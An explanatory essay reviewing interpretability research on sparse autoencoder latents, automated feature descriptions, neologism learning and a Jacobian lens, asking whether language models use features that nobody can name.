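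This is good evidence that large dictionaries contain combinations, which the sparsity penalty rewards, but weaker evidence that GPT-2 has no feature for Einstein. The meta-latents accounted for only 55 per cent of the variation in the directions, and the rest may include whatever is specific to Einstein. Later layers can also use a direction as a unit even if its components are familiar. To settle whether they do, a researcher would have to intervene on the Einstein direction and on its components separately, and compare the effects.

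Familiar features can look strange when a latent combines them. The latent for the Android operating system broke down into mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities. These fit together because Google, which develops Android, is based in California, but a less obvious combination of three familiar features could look like a single feature with no name.

### Making dictionaries agree

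Restricting where a dictionary's directions can point can make the dictionary more stable. Ordinary autoencoders let them point anywhere, and in tests on vision models, small changes to the training data could change the learned directions considerably. Older dictionary learning methods were more stable but reconstructed activations less accurately. *Archetypal SAE* (2025) keeps the autoencoder but requires each direction to be a weighted average of real activations, with nonnegative weights that sum to 1, which made the directions more stable than those of ordinary autoencoders.

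Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the latents of several autoencoders, removed near-duplicates, and built a new dictionary from those most likely to reappear. After brief further training, the new dictionary reconstructed activations almost as well as an ordinary one. But the training also made some of the latents less reproducible, which suggests that less reproducible latents help reconstruct activations.

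A more stable dictionary is easier to study, but the same error can appear in every run. Absorption, where one latent fires in place of another on some inputs, lowers the training loss, so it can recur with every seed. Selecting for stability could also remove real features that lie in a crowded region. Reproducibility is best treated as evidence that a latent reflects something in the activations, but showing that the model uses it as a unit takes further work.

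### Dictionaries of untrained networks

Researchers often judge an autoencoder by whether people or language models can describe its latents. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this measure by training autoencoders on Pythia models whose weights, 70 million to 6.9 billion per model, had been replaced with random numbers. A language model then described a sample of each autoencoder's latents and used the descriptions to judge which words in new texts would activate those latents.

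In many settings, the random networks scored about as well as the trained ones, both on these descriptions and on how accurately the autoencoder rebuilt the activations. The gap narrowed as the models grew. Heap and colleagues also tried a control that gave the network fresh random noise in place of a word each time it appeared, and the descriptions then did barely better than chance.

The control suggests that latents can score well just by responding to particular words. A random network still turns the word "Tuesday" into much the same numbers each time, and the word is rare in most text. An autoencoder can therefore learn a latent for "Tuesday", and the description "the word Tuesday" will predict it almost perfectly. Heap and colleagues found that latents from random networks tended to respond to one word or a few. In trained networks, but not in random ones, latents in later layers responded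 to a wider range of words than those in earlier layers, which would make sense if the later layers represent more abstract things.

A high score shows that a description fits a latent, but not that the latent reflects anything the network learned in training. The same problem applies to the ordinary names that most latents in a dictionary receive. If an untrained network also yields thousands of latents with ordinary names, then the names in a trained network's dictionary may partly reflect the input text, and they are poor evidence that the network's learned features are ordinary.

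Stability across training seeds is a better check here. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on a random version of GPT-2, few latents reappeared with a different seed, although the latents' automatic descriptions could still score well. An unnamed latent that reappears reliably would therefore be a more promising candidate for a learned feature than a well-described one that doesn't.

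### Losing to a simple probe

If latents are the model's own units, they should be useful for detecting and changing what the model represents. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) tested detection on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player. It compared simple classifiers trained on Gemma 2 9B's activations with classifiers trained on an autoencoder's latents for those activations. It also tested scarce data, wrong labels and lopsided classes, where autoencoders might have had an advantage. The classifiers trained on latents did not perform better in any of these settings.

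A second comparison in 2025, by Wu and others, used 500 concepts and the smaller Gemma 2 2B. Four simpler methods detected the concepts better than an autoencoder did. For steering, which means making the model write about a chosen concept, the autoencoder worked less well than further training or asking the model. Google DeepMind's interpretability team then announced that it would give autoencoder research lower priority.

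Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, accept these results but think they test autoencoders on the wrong task. In each test, the researcher already had the concept and gave it to the method. It is unsurprising that autoencoders did worse at this, they argue, because a reconstruction contains less information than the original activation. Autoencoders are useful when the researcher doesn't know which concept to look for, and a probe can't be used then because it needs labels.

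Their examples are persuasive on this narrower point. Movva and others trained autoencoders on news headlines, selected the latents that best predicted how many readers would respond, and had a language model describe them. These hypotheses passed statistical tests more often than those from methods without an autoencoder. Lindsey and others used a close relative of the autoencoder to study how a language model writes a rhyming couplet. When the first line ended in "grab it", a unit for "rabbit" was active before the model began the second line, and interventions supported the conclusion that the model was planning its rhyme.

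However, Peng, Movva and colleagues use "unknown" for a concept that the researcher couldn't have specified in advance as the answer. In their example, a researcher already knows what surprise is and discovers that it predicts clicks. They also define a concept by its description in ordinary language, so a latent that nobody can describe would drop out of the headline study before anyone tested it.

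One case from Lindsey and others goes a little beyond existing vocabulary. When they had a model add 36 and 59, they found a unit for a final digit of 5 and another for sums of roughly 40 plus roughly 50. Few people have ever needed the second concept, so they had to invent a description for it, though the description is easy to understand.

Despite the defenders' argument, the comparisons still suggest that autoencoders miss some features. Researchers can use labels to check how well an autoencoder captures properties such as whether someone is a basketball player or whether a tweet is happy. In those tests, the latents offered no advantage over the raw activations and sometimes did worse. If autoencoders lose information about these properties, they probably also lose information about properties that people can't check.

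### Which latents are real?

Faced with thousands of latents, a researcher who looks for ones that correlate with something will find some by luck. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, adapts a statistical method called knockoffs to limit such false discoveries. The method creates a fake copy of each latent. The copy is correlated with the other latents in the same way as the original but carries no extra information about the label. A classifier then learns to predict the label from the originals and the copies together, and each latent's score is

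W = |weight of the original| − |weight of the copy|

A useless latent is as likely to lose to its fake copy as to beat it, so the number of latents that lose by at least a given margin gives an estimate of how many won by that margin by chance. Enkhbayar tested the 512 most active latents at one layer of Pythia 70M on 4,096 sentences from film reviews labelled positive or negative. He found that 129 latents beat their copies by at least 0.158. He had limited false discoveries to 10 per cent, which for 129 winning latents allows at most 11 to lose by that margin. Whether this limit holds depends on how well the copies imitate the original latents, and he made them with a bell-curve approximation that may fit mostly inactive latents poorly.

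Enkhbayar concludes that about a quarter of the latents carry real signal and the rest are noise or spurious correlations, but the test doesn't support so strong a conclusion. It identifies latents that help predict a human label. A latent for French would probably fail a test based on the sentiment of English film reviews, however much the model used it. In its current form, the test also provides no evidence about features nobody has labelled. An unnamed latent could pass if researchers used a label taken from the model's behaviour, such as whether the model makes a certain kind of mistake.

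In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) ask the more basic question of whether there is a true list of features to find. They make the usual sparse coding assumptions that the features are a fixed list of well-spread directions and that at most K of them are active at once. They prove that if the features also occur in sufficiently varied combinations, this list is the only efficient one. No other list can reproduce every activation with fewer than K directions at a time, and any shorter list needs at least 2K for some inputs.

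In their illustration, someone sees a tree beside a pavement every day and coins one word for the pair. To mention the tree alone, she would need a second word meaning "without the pavement", so she would have as many words as if she had one for the tree and one for the pavement.

Under further assumptions about the training data, a dictionary that is too small provably still recovers the most common features on the list. This result leads to predictions that can be tested without knowing the list. Many latents in a small dictionary should reappear in all larger ones. Dictionaries trained on different texts should share the features common to both. A large enough dictionary should contain both broad features and their narrower cases.

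They tested these predictions on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single vector. About 70 per cent of the directions in dictionaries of 4,096 latents had a match in each of five larger dictionaries, the largest with 131,072 latents. Dictionaries trained on different texts shared 26 to 59 per cent of their directions. For principal component analysis, an older method that finds the directions of greatest variation, the typical figure was 1 per cent.

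The third prediction conflicts most directly with earlier findings. As the dictionary grew, the latent for texts beginning with "a" first split into narrower ones such as "ab" and "ap", but a good latent for "a" returned in still larger dictionaries. This temporary loss disappeared when Peng, Kleinberg and Garg let the smaller dictionaries use as many active latents as the largest, so splitting may come mainly from allowing too few active latents. That could explain part of the disagreement with Leask and colleagues. Their largest GPT-2 dictionary had 128 times as many latents as the smallest but only about nine more active at a time, whereas Peng, Kleinberg and Garg raised the number of active latents from 32 to 128.

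However, Paulo and Belrose found that allowing more active latents made TopK dictionaries agree less from one seed to another, as did Gerasimov and colleagues. Embedding models may also be easier cases than the inner layers of a chatbot. And when one feature always accompanies another, the theorem guarantees that a dictionary will identify when each is active, but not that it will recover each feature's exact direction, which researchers need in order to intervene.

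If the theory is right, there is a fact about which features a model has, including unnamed ones. A common unnamed feature should reappear in larger dictionaries and on different texts, which would be a good reason to keep studying it after the first attempts to describe it fail. Rare features are much harder to recover. If the frequency of features falls with the square of their rank, the number of features the theorem guarantees a dictionary will recover grows only with the square root of the dictionary's size, so doubling that number takes four times as many latents. In simulations, dictionaries recovered far more features than the theorem guarantees.

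## What happens to features that nobody can describe?

Training an autoencoder produces thousands of latents that are numbered but have no descriptions. To find out what a latent stands for, a researcher can read texts that activate it and look for something they share. At five minutes per latent, a dictionary of 131,072 latents would take one person more than five years of full-time work, so researchers mostly leave the reading to language models.

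### How a latent gets its label

In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) set out a procedure that many later studies follow. They ran 10 million tokens of text (words or pieces of words) through a model and recorded where each latent was active. For each latent, they showed a language model 40 short passages with the activating words marked and asked what the passages had in common. A language model then had to predict, from the description alone, which new passages would activate the latent.

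One latent was active in passages such as "were forced to retreat" and "want to quickly circle back". The language model described it as responding to words for movement or change, often a return or a reversal. Describing a million latents this way costs about 200 dollars.

Two of the scores that Paulo and colleagues introduced are now common. In detection, the language model uses the description to sort passages that activate the latent from passages that don't. In fuzzing, it uses the description to judge whether the words marked in a passage are the ones that activate the latent. Guessing gives about 0.5 on either score. A description that identifies the right word but misses the context can do well on fuzzing and worse on detection.

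The number of latents that count as well described depends on the standard. *Understanding, Predicting, and Steering LLM Behavior via Representational Effective Theory* (2026) labels each latent with the five tokens that activate it most strongly. Of 131,072 latents, 99 per cent received a label, and the rest had none only because they had never been active. A latent can receive a label even if its five tokens have nothing in common.

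*Superposition Without Interference?* (2026) uses a harder test, in which a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, described 2,000 latents and then had to pick, from five passages, the one that fitted each description. It was right 37 to 47 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. Some of the failures may be due to the small model rather than the latents.

In *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026), three researchers who had worked with autoencoders each spent about two hours examining a dictionary of 16,384 latents from Gemma 2 9B, with three automatic descriptions for every latent. They judged 45 to 51 per cent of the latents well explained and 43 to 46 per cent noisy, meaning that the examples had no coherent pattern. For the other 5 to 9 per cent, the descriptions had missed a pattern that the researchers could see.

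These shares are rough. Each researcher gave a final label to only about 90 latents, and a simple classifier used those judgements to label the rest. When Kim and colleagues compared the labels with a more careful reference set, the researchers' own labels scored 0.60 to 0.65 for agreement, where 1 is perfect, and the classifier's scored 0.23 to 0.29.

The noisy group matters most for the question about names, because the researchers would have put any latent there if it followed a pattern they couldn't see. Their scheme has no category for a coherent latent that nobody can describe. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that latents with several meanings, and latents best understood through the model's output, may need categories of their own.

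### Where human concepts enter

An autoencoder's training doesn't refer to human concepts, but the process of describing its latents introduces them at several points, starting with the choice of examples. Paulo and colleagues studied one dictionary of about 131,000 latents in which 30 per cent were active no more than 200 times in 10 million tokens, and half of those were never active. Studies often leave such latents out. *DLM-Scope* (2026), for example, skips any latent with fewer than an estimated 15 activations in its sample. The example passages are also short. Paulo and colleagues use 32 tokens and leave latents that depend on longer contexts for future work. A passage of that length would not reveal a latent that tracked whether a contract contradicts its first page.

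The describing model learned to write from human text and has to answer in human words. In their survey *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, Feldhus and Kopf (2025) raise the open question of whether such models favour simple descriptions, such as "names of cities", and miss relations, such as the agreement between a subject and its verb. *SAEExplainer* (2026) reports that invented and overly general descriptions are widespread.

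The score is then higher for latents that a description fits. Paulo and colleagues expect some latents to have no simple description and to score badly, which is reasonable if the score is meant to assess the description. But researchers also average the scores to judge whole dictionaries, as *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) does, and a dictionary that recovers nameless features gets a lower average as a result.

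Some scores also leave out the borderline cases. *Semantic Regexes* (2025) has a language model rate each text 0, 1 or 2 for how well it matches a description, and discards the texts rated 1 before computing two of its measures. The discarded texts are the most likely to show where a latent differs from the human concept in its label.

Finally, researchers choose which latents to report. *Interpretable Company Similarity with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) uses latents to group similar companies. The 1 per cent of latents that mattered for the largest number of groups had an interpretability score of 80 per cent, while the average latent scored 62 per cent. Someone who saw only those top latents would think the dictionary easier to read than it is. A paper that illustrates its method with a page of neat labels gives the same impression.

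### Why a description fails

Suppose the description of latent 812 has a detection score of 0.55, barely better than guessing. The latent may be noise, a direction the autoencoder learned that matches nothing in the model. It may mix several features that each have an ordinary description. It may have an ordinary description that the language model missed. Or it may correspond to a single feature of the model that nobody can describe.

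Retraining the autoencoder with new seeds helps identify noise. A researcher can also test whether the examples that activate a latent have anything in common without having to describe it. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) gave a language model 15 passages that activate a latent and asked for ten new ones like them. They didn't include a description of the latent because, in early trials, adding one made the new passages less likely to activate it. The latent's sensitivity is the share of new passages that activate it. If the original passages have nothing in common, the new ones should rarely activate the latent.

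To check for a mixture, a researcher can sort the examples into groups and describe each group separately. To check for a poor description, she can try a better describer. *FADE* (2025) reports that larger language models and more examples both improve descriptions. If these tests work as intended, the results should look roughly like this:

| Reason for the low score | New seeds | Imitated passages | Better describer |
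|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | Latent rarely reappears | Mostly inactive | No improvement |
| Mixture | Latent may reappear | Often active | Improves with several descriptions |
| Poor description | Latent usually reappears | Mostly active | Improves |
| Coherent but undescribed | Latent usually reappears | Mostly active | No improvement |

Only the last column distinguishes a poor description from a missing one, and "no improvement" means only that nobody has found a better description yet. An apparent improvement can also be misleading. One researcher who worked with Kim and colleagues read the suggested description "missing" before looking at a latent's examples, found few matches and rejected it. After looking more closely, the researcher noticed phrases such as "citation omitted" and accepted the description. The pattern may have been real, but Kim and colleagues treat this as a case of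 anchoring, in which someone sees a pattern because a description has suggested it.

Tian and colleagues found latents with high sensitivity but low description scores, which makes them candidates for nameless features. When the researchers inspected these latents, they found that most had patterns a person could read, and they attributed the low scores mainly to noise in the automatic scoring. Most of the candidates in this dictionary therefore turned out to be badly described.

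However, they kept only 2,061 of the 10,000 latents they had sampled from a dictionary of about a million. They removed latents that were too rare and latents that stopped responding to their own examples once the passages were shortened. The second group could include any that depend on long contexts. The test also works only if a language model can imitate the pattern. If GPT-4.1 mini, which wrote the new passages, couldn't identify what the examples had in common, a coherent latent would look like noise.

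### Good labels that mislead

A high score doesn't guarantee that the label is right either. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) discusses a unit that responds at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". An earlier scoring method gave a high score to a description that covered every use of "stop". Suppose 1,000 passages in a large collection contain "stop" and 100 of them activate the unit. The description "stop" fits all 100, and a few dozen passages drawn at random from those that don't activate the unit probably won't contain the word. The description then sorts the test passages perfectly, although 900 of the passages containing "stop" don't activate the unit. The problem gets worse in larger dictionaries, whose units are more specific.

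Descriptions based on the examples that activate a latent most strongly can miss what it does when it activates weakly. Kondapaneni, Mac Aodha and Perona (2025), in *Representational Difference Explanations*, compared two versions of a small network that recognizes the handwritten digits 3, 5 and 8, one 94 per cent accurate and the other, after more training, 98 per cent. They split each network's activations into parts with an older form of dictionary learning and looked at the images that activated each part most strongly. These images were practically the same for both networks. The networks differed on images that the less accurate one was unsure about, and those images activated the parts only weakly. A sparse autoencoder didn't reveal the difference either.

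Their own method starts by comparing how close together the two networks place every pair of images. It then groups the images that only one network places close together. A person still has to look at the groups, but the method can find a difference that nobody has named. Another remedy is to sample weaker examples for the descriptions, though Paulo and colleagues found that this can make the descriptions too broad to be useful.

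A latent can also be inactive on texts that fit its label. Of the latents that Tian and colleagues kept, 1,347 had description scores of at least 0.9, but 82 of these activated on no more than half of the imitated passages, and 23 on no more than a fifth. To check whether the imitations were at fault, people compared real examples with 62 imitations that had failed to activate their latent, without knowing which were which. They rated 79 per cent of the failed imitations and 83 per cent of the real examples indistinguishable from the latent's examples.

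Average sensitivity fell as dictionaries grew, from 0.92–0.94 with about 65,000 latents to 0.85–0.87 with about a million. It also fell in Matryoshka autoencoders, whose nested dictionaries are meant to work better at large sizes.

Kim and colleagues describe a latent that responded to "station", "static", "Stanford" and seemingly every other word beginning with "sta", except for "state", which had its own latent. The description of each latent looked accurate until a researcher compared the two. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* also warns that latents can be readable individually without being clearly distinct from one another. The description score does little to reveal such gaps. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) examined latents that respond to a noun but stop responding when an adjective is added, and found only a weak tendency for them to have lower scores.

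Absorption explains some of these gaps. Others could mark the boundary of a concept that the model uses and people don't, in which case the familiar label would hide an unfamiliar feature. The sensitivity test finds the gaps but doesn't show which kind each one is.

### Looking for unknown concepts

Peng, Movva and colleagues recommend autoencoders for discovering unknown concepts. One of their main examples is Movva and others' study of headlines, in which each latent's description became a hypothesis, such as "headlines about protests get more clicks". Human raters found these hypotheses more helpful than ones produced without an autoencoder.

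Movva and others also applied autoencoders to data in which people had chosen between two answers from a language model. They found that people often preferred toxic answers and seldom preferred ones that emphasized environmental sustainability. Few researchers would have thought to test for the second pattern. But environmental sustainability is a familiar concept, so only its link to people's choices was unknown.

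Once a latent has a description, a language model can check every headline against it, and the researcher can test the hypothesis on the results without using the activations again. Peng and colleagues consider this an advantage because the test then doesn't depend on the latent being reliable. If the protest latent fails to activate on some headlines about protests, the test still counts them.

When researchers define a concept by its description, they lose anything in the latent that the description misses. Suppose a latent has a correlation of 0.30 with clicks, but its description, applied to the same headlines, has a correlation of only 0.05. The researcher would reject the hypothesis, although the latent predicts clicks fairly well. If the latent still had a correlation of about 0.30 on new headlines, something the description missed would be affecting readers, or at least be correlated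 with whatever does. She could report this result under the latent's number and leave the description for later. An autoencoder used this way could discover a predictor that was unknown in the stronger sense of having no description.

### Describing a latent by what it does

Some latents are easier to describe by their effects than by the texts that activate them. Paulo and colleagues found one that had a detection score of about 0.6 and whose inputs had no simple description. When active, it made the model write words related to reputation. A researcher who looked only at the inputs might have dismissed it as noise.

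One proposed score is based on interventions. A researcher changes the latent while the model is generating text, then measures how much more probability a language model assigns to the description after reading the altered text than after reading text generated normally. *FADE* combines a similar measure with three others, since any single score can mislead. These methods still need a description to test.

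Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, work out a latent's role from the model's weights, without using descriptions or example texts. A language model stores a vector for every token it can write, and it chooses the next token by comparing its final activation with those vectors. Multiplying a latent's direction by a token's vector therefore estimates how much the latent raises that token's probability. One latent in Gemma 2 9B makes "freezer", "refrigeration", "ice" and "chilled" more likely. A similar calculation with the latent's encoder weights estimates which tokens activate it.

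Liu and Deng classify a latent as semantic if the ten tokens it promotes most are similar in spelling, their vectors are also similar, and its effect is concentrated on few tokens. On average, 24 per cent of latents in Gemma 2 2B and 26 per cent in Gemma 2 9B met all three conditions. These figures depend on cut-offs set at the median of one layer, and don't measure the share of latents that people can understand. A latent for insurance clauses that withdraw an earlier promise would probably fail, because no group of similar tokens corresponds to it.

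Many of the other latents may instead affect attention, the process by which a language model draws information from earlier tokens. Components called attention heads do this by computing a vector called a query for the current token and one called a key for each earlier token. The better a key matches the query, the more information the head takes from that token. A latent's direction can change the query, the key or both, and Liu and Deng also calculate these changes from the weights. They found latents at every depth that strongly affect some head in the next layer. In the Gemma models, latents that failed the semantic test generally had stronger links to attention than those that passed.

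They checked these predictions by setting latents to zero. For each latent they expected to affect what a head looks for, they chose a text that strongly activated it and a comparison latent active at the same position. In a typical pair, zeroing the first latent changed the head's attention at least 43 times as much as zeroing the comparison. For latents expected to attract attention from later tokens, the typical ratio was between 9 and 37.

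With this kind of account, a researcher can show that a latent changes which earlier tokens a particular attention head attends to, and she can predict the effect of removing the latent, even if she has no word for whatever activates it. But the calculation covers only the next layer's attention, and she can't learn from it what in the text the latent responds to.

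## Can a model put its own features into words?

Someone who describes a latent from example texts has to guess what the texts have in common. The model already uses the feature in the right places, so it might be a better source. Researchers have tried asking the model directly and computing words from its activations.

### Teaching a model a new word

In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) ask a model to put its own features into words. They build on the proposal by Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim that people should coin new words for machine concepts. The researchers add one new token, a neologism, with its own vector, and leave the rest of the model unchanged. They start with the vector of a neutral existing word, then train it.

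To teach a word for single-sentence answers, for example, researchers add the request "Give me a ~X answer" to ordinary questions, where ~X is the new word. Each question is paired with a single-sentence answer and one of the model's normal answers. Training adjusts the vector for ~X to make the single-sentence answer more probable relative to the normal one. Because the rest of the model stays frozen, the new word can only elicit behaviour that the model could already produce.

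The researchers then ask the model what ~X means, either by requesting synonyms or by asking twelve open questions, such as what ~X answers are like. The training examples contain no description of the word, but Google's small Gemma 3 4B model often gave a sensible reply. One word had been trained on deliberately incorrect answers, and Gemma described such answers as showing "a lack of complete, coherent, or meaningful answers".

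Gemma could have made this up, so Hewitt and colleagues put the description in the word's place in the prompt and measured whether the answers changed in the same way. They call this plug-in evaluation. The score is the share of the gap between Gemma's normal answers and the training examples that the description closes. Gemma's normal answers averaged 42.9 sentences and the single-sentence examples 1.2, so a description that brought the average down to 22 would close about half the gap. On 100 new questions, the scores in per cent were:

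| Concept | New word | Long description | First synonym | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36 | 39 | −1 | 24 |
| Short answers | 105 | 110 | 36 | 58 |
| Single sentence | 98 | 98 | 86 | 86 |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103 | 32 | 2 | 5 |
| Flattery | 103 | 100 | 17 | 33 |
| Refusal | 95 | 76 | 23 | 44 |
| Wrong answers | 103 | 127 | 13 | 24 |
| Average | 92 | 83 | 25 | 39 |

The long descriptions did nearly as well as the new words, but Gemini 2.5 Flash, a stronger model than Gemma, wrote them. It compared Gemma's replies to the twelve questions with and without the new word and summarized them as an instruction. The questions also included the request for a ~X answer, so Gemma's replies could display the property as well as describe it. If Gemma answered questions about the flattery word in a flattering tone, Gemini could infer the word's meaning from that tone. Hewitt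 and colleagues suspect that something like this happened with the word for frequent use of "like". The average of 83 per cent therefore probably overstates how well Gemma can explain its new words.

The score of 127 per cent for wrong answers shows a limit of the test, because a description can produce the measured effect without meaning the same as the word it replaces. The instructions in Gemini's summary were to reply with a random word or a string of random characters, or to refuse to engage. Such replies score highly for wrongness, but they are a different kind of wrong answer from "Lyon is the capital of France".

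### A "lack" answer

In an early experiment, Hewitt and colleagues asked Gemma for ten synonyms of its word for single-sentence answers, and the list included "lack". When they added "Give me a lack answer" to ordinary questions, Gemma's average answer fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, about 65 per cent of the way to a single sentence. When they asked for a tiramisu recipe this way, Gemma listed three ingredients and added "Repeat." The request also worked on Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose median answer fell from 37 sentences to 4.

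Hewitt and colleagues call "lack" a machine-only synonym, a word that people see as unrelated to the word it stands in for but that has the same effect on a model. The other synonyms Gemma offered for single-sentence answers varied in their effect. "Statement" closed 86 per cent of the gap and "text" 60 per cent, while "record" had no effect.

It is less clear that only machines would understand "lack". A person asked for a "lack" answer might also guess that something should be left out, but testing this would require giving people the same request. Gemma and Gemini both come from Google, so they may share the association because of similar training.

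Some of the other synonyms may reflect the existing vectors that the researchers used as starting points for the new words. The word for short answers started from the vector for "accurate", and its synonyms included "exact", "precise" and "accurate" itself. The words for flattery and for frequent use of "like" both started from the vector for "single". Gemma's synonyms included "unique" and "unrivaled" for the flattery word, and "solitary" and "lone" for the "like" word. If training moved each vector only as far as it had to, part of the old meaning may have survived. Some of these synonyms still worked. "Precise" closed 48 per cent of the gap for short answers, and "unrivaled" closed 25 per cent of the gap for flattery.

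The concept in the "lack" case is brevity, which people already have a name for. Only its link to the word "lack" is strange. But the case shows that a model's descriptions of its own features can mislead. If a model labelled one of its features "lack", a reader would naturally think of absence or shortage and might never guess that the feature shortens answers.

### Do existing words suffice?

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim conceded that existing words may be able to describe any machine concept, but argued that short new names are more convenient and easier to combine.

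For most of the concepts tested, the results favour the opponent. In five of the seven rows of the table, the long description scored within three points of the new word or beat it. Hewitt and colleagues also trained words for five more elaborate concepts, such as a vocabulary of islands and surrounding water. Answers written with the new words scored an average of 1.79 out of 2, and answers written from the English descriptions scored 1.82. This isn't surprising, because the researchers had produced the training answers by giving a model English instructions, so existing words were already enough to define these concepts.

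One concept came from a measurement instead. An answer counted as "likely" if Gemini gave it a higher average probability than it gave a reference answer. The researchers trained a word for this together with words for short answers and for answers with many numbers. Gemma's answers were likely by this measure 28 per cent of the time when its prompt included five examples of likely answers, and 67 per cent of the time with the new word.

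"Likely" can be defined in one sentence, but the definition wouldn't help a person write a likely answer, because it doesn't tell her which phrases Gemini assigns high probability. The trained word carries some of that information, which makes it better evidence for new words than the seven concepts in the table. However, the new word was compared with five examples, and a long description of the phrases Gemini assigns high probability might have done better. For short answers, the examples succeeded 92 per cent of the time and the new word 74 per cent.

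The experiment is also relevant to the argument that short names are easier to combine. When the researchers asked for answers that were short, numerical and likely all at once, the new words scored 0.48 and the examples scored 0.39. The score combines the three requirements and is low if the answers fail any one of them.

Like a probe, a neologism depends on the examples a researcher chooses, so the method doesn't find unnamed features by itself. But the researcher who recovered latent 4017 could train a word on answers that strongly activate it and then ask the model what the word means. If the word reliably activated the latent but none of the model's descriptions did, she would have a candidate for a feature that the model can use but can't describe.

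### Computing words from an activation

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) compute words from a model's activations without asking the model to describe them. An older method, the logit lens, uses the matrix W_U, which contains the token vectors that a model compares with its final activation to choose the next token. The logit lens applies W_U to the activation of an earlier layer, as if the remaining layers did nothing. This mostly gives nonsense in early layers because they represent things along different directions from the last layer.

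The Jacobian lens first converts the earlier activation into the last layer's terms, using a matrix J:

- J = average of ∂h_final(t′)/∂h(t)
- word scores = softmax(W_U · norm(J·h(t)))

Here h(t) is the activation at one layer and one position t in the text, and h_final(t′) is the last layer's activation at the same position or a later one. The expression after "average of" is a Jacobian, a table of how fast each number in the final activation changes when each number in the earlier activation increases slightly. Each layer has its own J, which is the average of these tables over positions and over 1,000 texts. The norm step rescales the result, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

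The averaging removes effects that depend on a single context. Suppose raising the activation slightly along some direction changes the later score for "spider" at a rate of 4 in one text, 3 in a second and −1 in a third. The average rate is 2, so the direction generally makes the model more likely to output "spider" at some point. If the rates were 4, −3 and −1, the average would be 0, and the direction would have no general connection with the word.

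The lens gives every token a direction at each layer, and the strength of "spider" is measured along its direction. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8". The word "spider" is in neither the prompt nor the answer, but the lens detects it at middle layers. When the researchers swapped the activation's strengths for "spider" and "ant", the answer changed to "6". Across 50 prompts with an unspoken intermediate step, such swaps produced the matching new answer 70 per cent of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and 54 per cent in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

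*J-Space* (2026), an article on the Hugging Face website, repeats the reading but not the swap on an open Gemma model with 34 layers. For the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has", the Jacobian lens ranked "spiders" first at layers 22 to 24. The logit lens showed "spider" and "legs" only after layer 26.

### A small part that controls what the model reports

A vocabulary has more tokens than an activation has numbers, so some combination of token directions could rebuild any activation exactly. Gurnee and colleagues therefore combine only a few directions at a time, typically no more than 25, and allow no negative strengths. They call the set of activations that can be built this way the J-space. It resembles an autoencoder's dictionary in which every latent is labeled with a word.

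In the layers they measured, the J-space part accounted for at most 10 percentage points more of the variation in activations than random directions did. They also studied vectors for particular concepts, each made by recording the activation before the model answered "Tell me about" the concept and subtracting the average for 100 other concepts. The J-space part accounted for a median of only 6 to 7 per cent of the variation in these vectors.

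The small J-space part of the vector had most of the influence on what the model reported. The researchers asked the model to think of an item in a category, such as a sport, and then to name it. Before it answered, they swapped the vector for its choice with the vector for another item. Swapping only the J-space parts put the new item among the model's five most probable answers in 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent when they swapped only the remainders. Swapping the lens's own token directions worked in 88 per cent. All the changes were scaled to the same size, so the remainder's weaker effect wasn't due to a smaller change. When the researchers also held the relevant lens readings at their original values, the remainder's effect fell to zero.

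The researchers had partly built this result into the method, because they chose the lens directions for their effect on later words. A test of silent reasoning is more informative. For prompts like the one about the spider, they averaged activations from many texts that implied the same unspoken concept, then split the resulting vector into a J-space part and a remainder. Swapping the J-space part changed the answer as intended in 61 per cent of trials, and swapping the remainder did so in 28 per cent. When they held the J-space readings fixed, swapping the remainder worked in only 6 per cent. The model therefore reasons with much the same directions that it uses to report.

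In another experiment, the researchers told the model that they might have implanted a thought and asked what it was. When they added the direction for "lightning" to its activations, it answered "lightning". Across 100 concepts, it named the added one in most trials. But each concept was a single token, so the experiment doesn't show what a model would report if someone added a direction that no word describes.

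### What the other 90 per cent contains

Variation is a poor measure of how much of a model's activity is foreign to human language, because a few strong features can account for more variation than many weak ones. The 10 per cent figure therefore doesn't show that more than nine tenths of the activity is foreign. *J-Space* also points out that the figure is neither a share of the model's dimensions nor an amount of information.

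Some activity outside the J-space represents concepts that have ordinary names. Gurnee and colleagues trained a probe for the past tense and removed the J-space part from its direction. On past-tense sentences, the probe's reading rose by six standard deviations, while the word "past" stayed far down the lens's ranking. In another test, the model continued a text with line breaks in roughly the right places, which requires tracking each line's length, but no numbers appeared in the lens. When the researchers asked how long the line was, numbers appeared, and changing them changed the answer. The same information can therefore affect the model's writing without being in the J-space, and enter the J-space when a question requires it.

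The researchers also compared the lens with a sparse autoencoder's latents. After setting aside latents that mainly trigger an immediate next word, they found that at most about 15 per cent of the latents lined up with a few token directions. Those that didn't line up included one for the variable that counts down in a program's loop, one for the first digit of a page range in a citation and one for section headings in academic papers. The researchers write that such latents encode "no nameable concept", but their own labels describe them clearly. These latents lack a one-word name, which is much weaker than lacking any description. The three examples also don't show that everything else outside the J-space can be described, because researchers would be unlikely to choose a latent they couldn't describe as an example.

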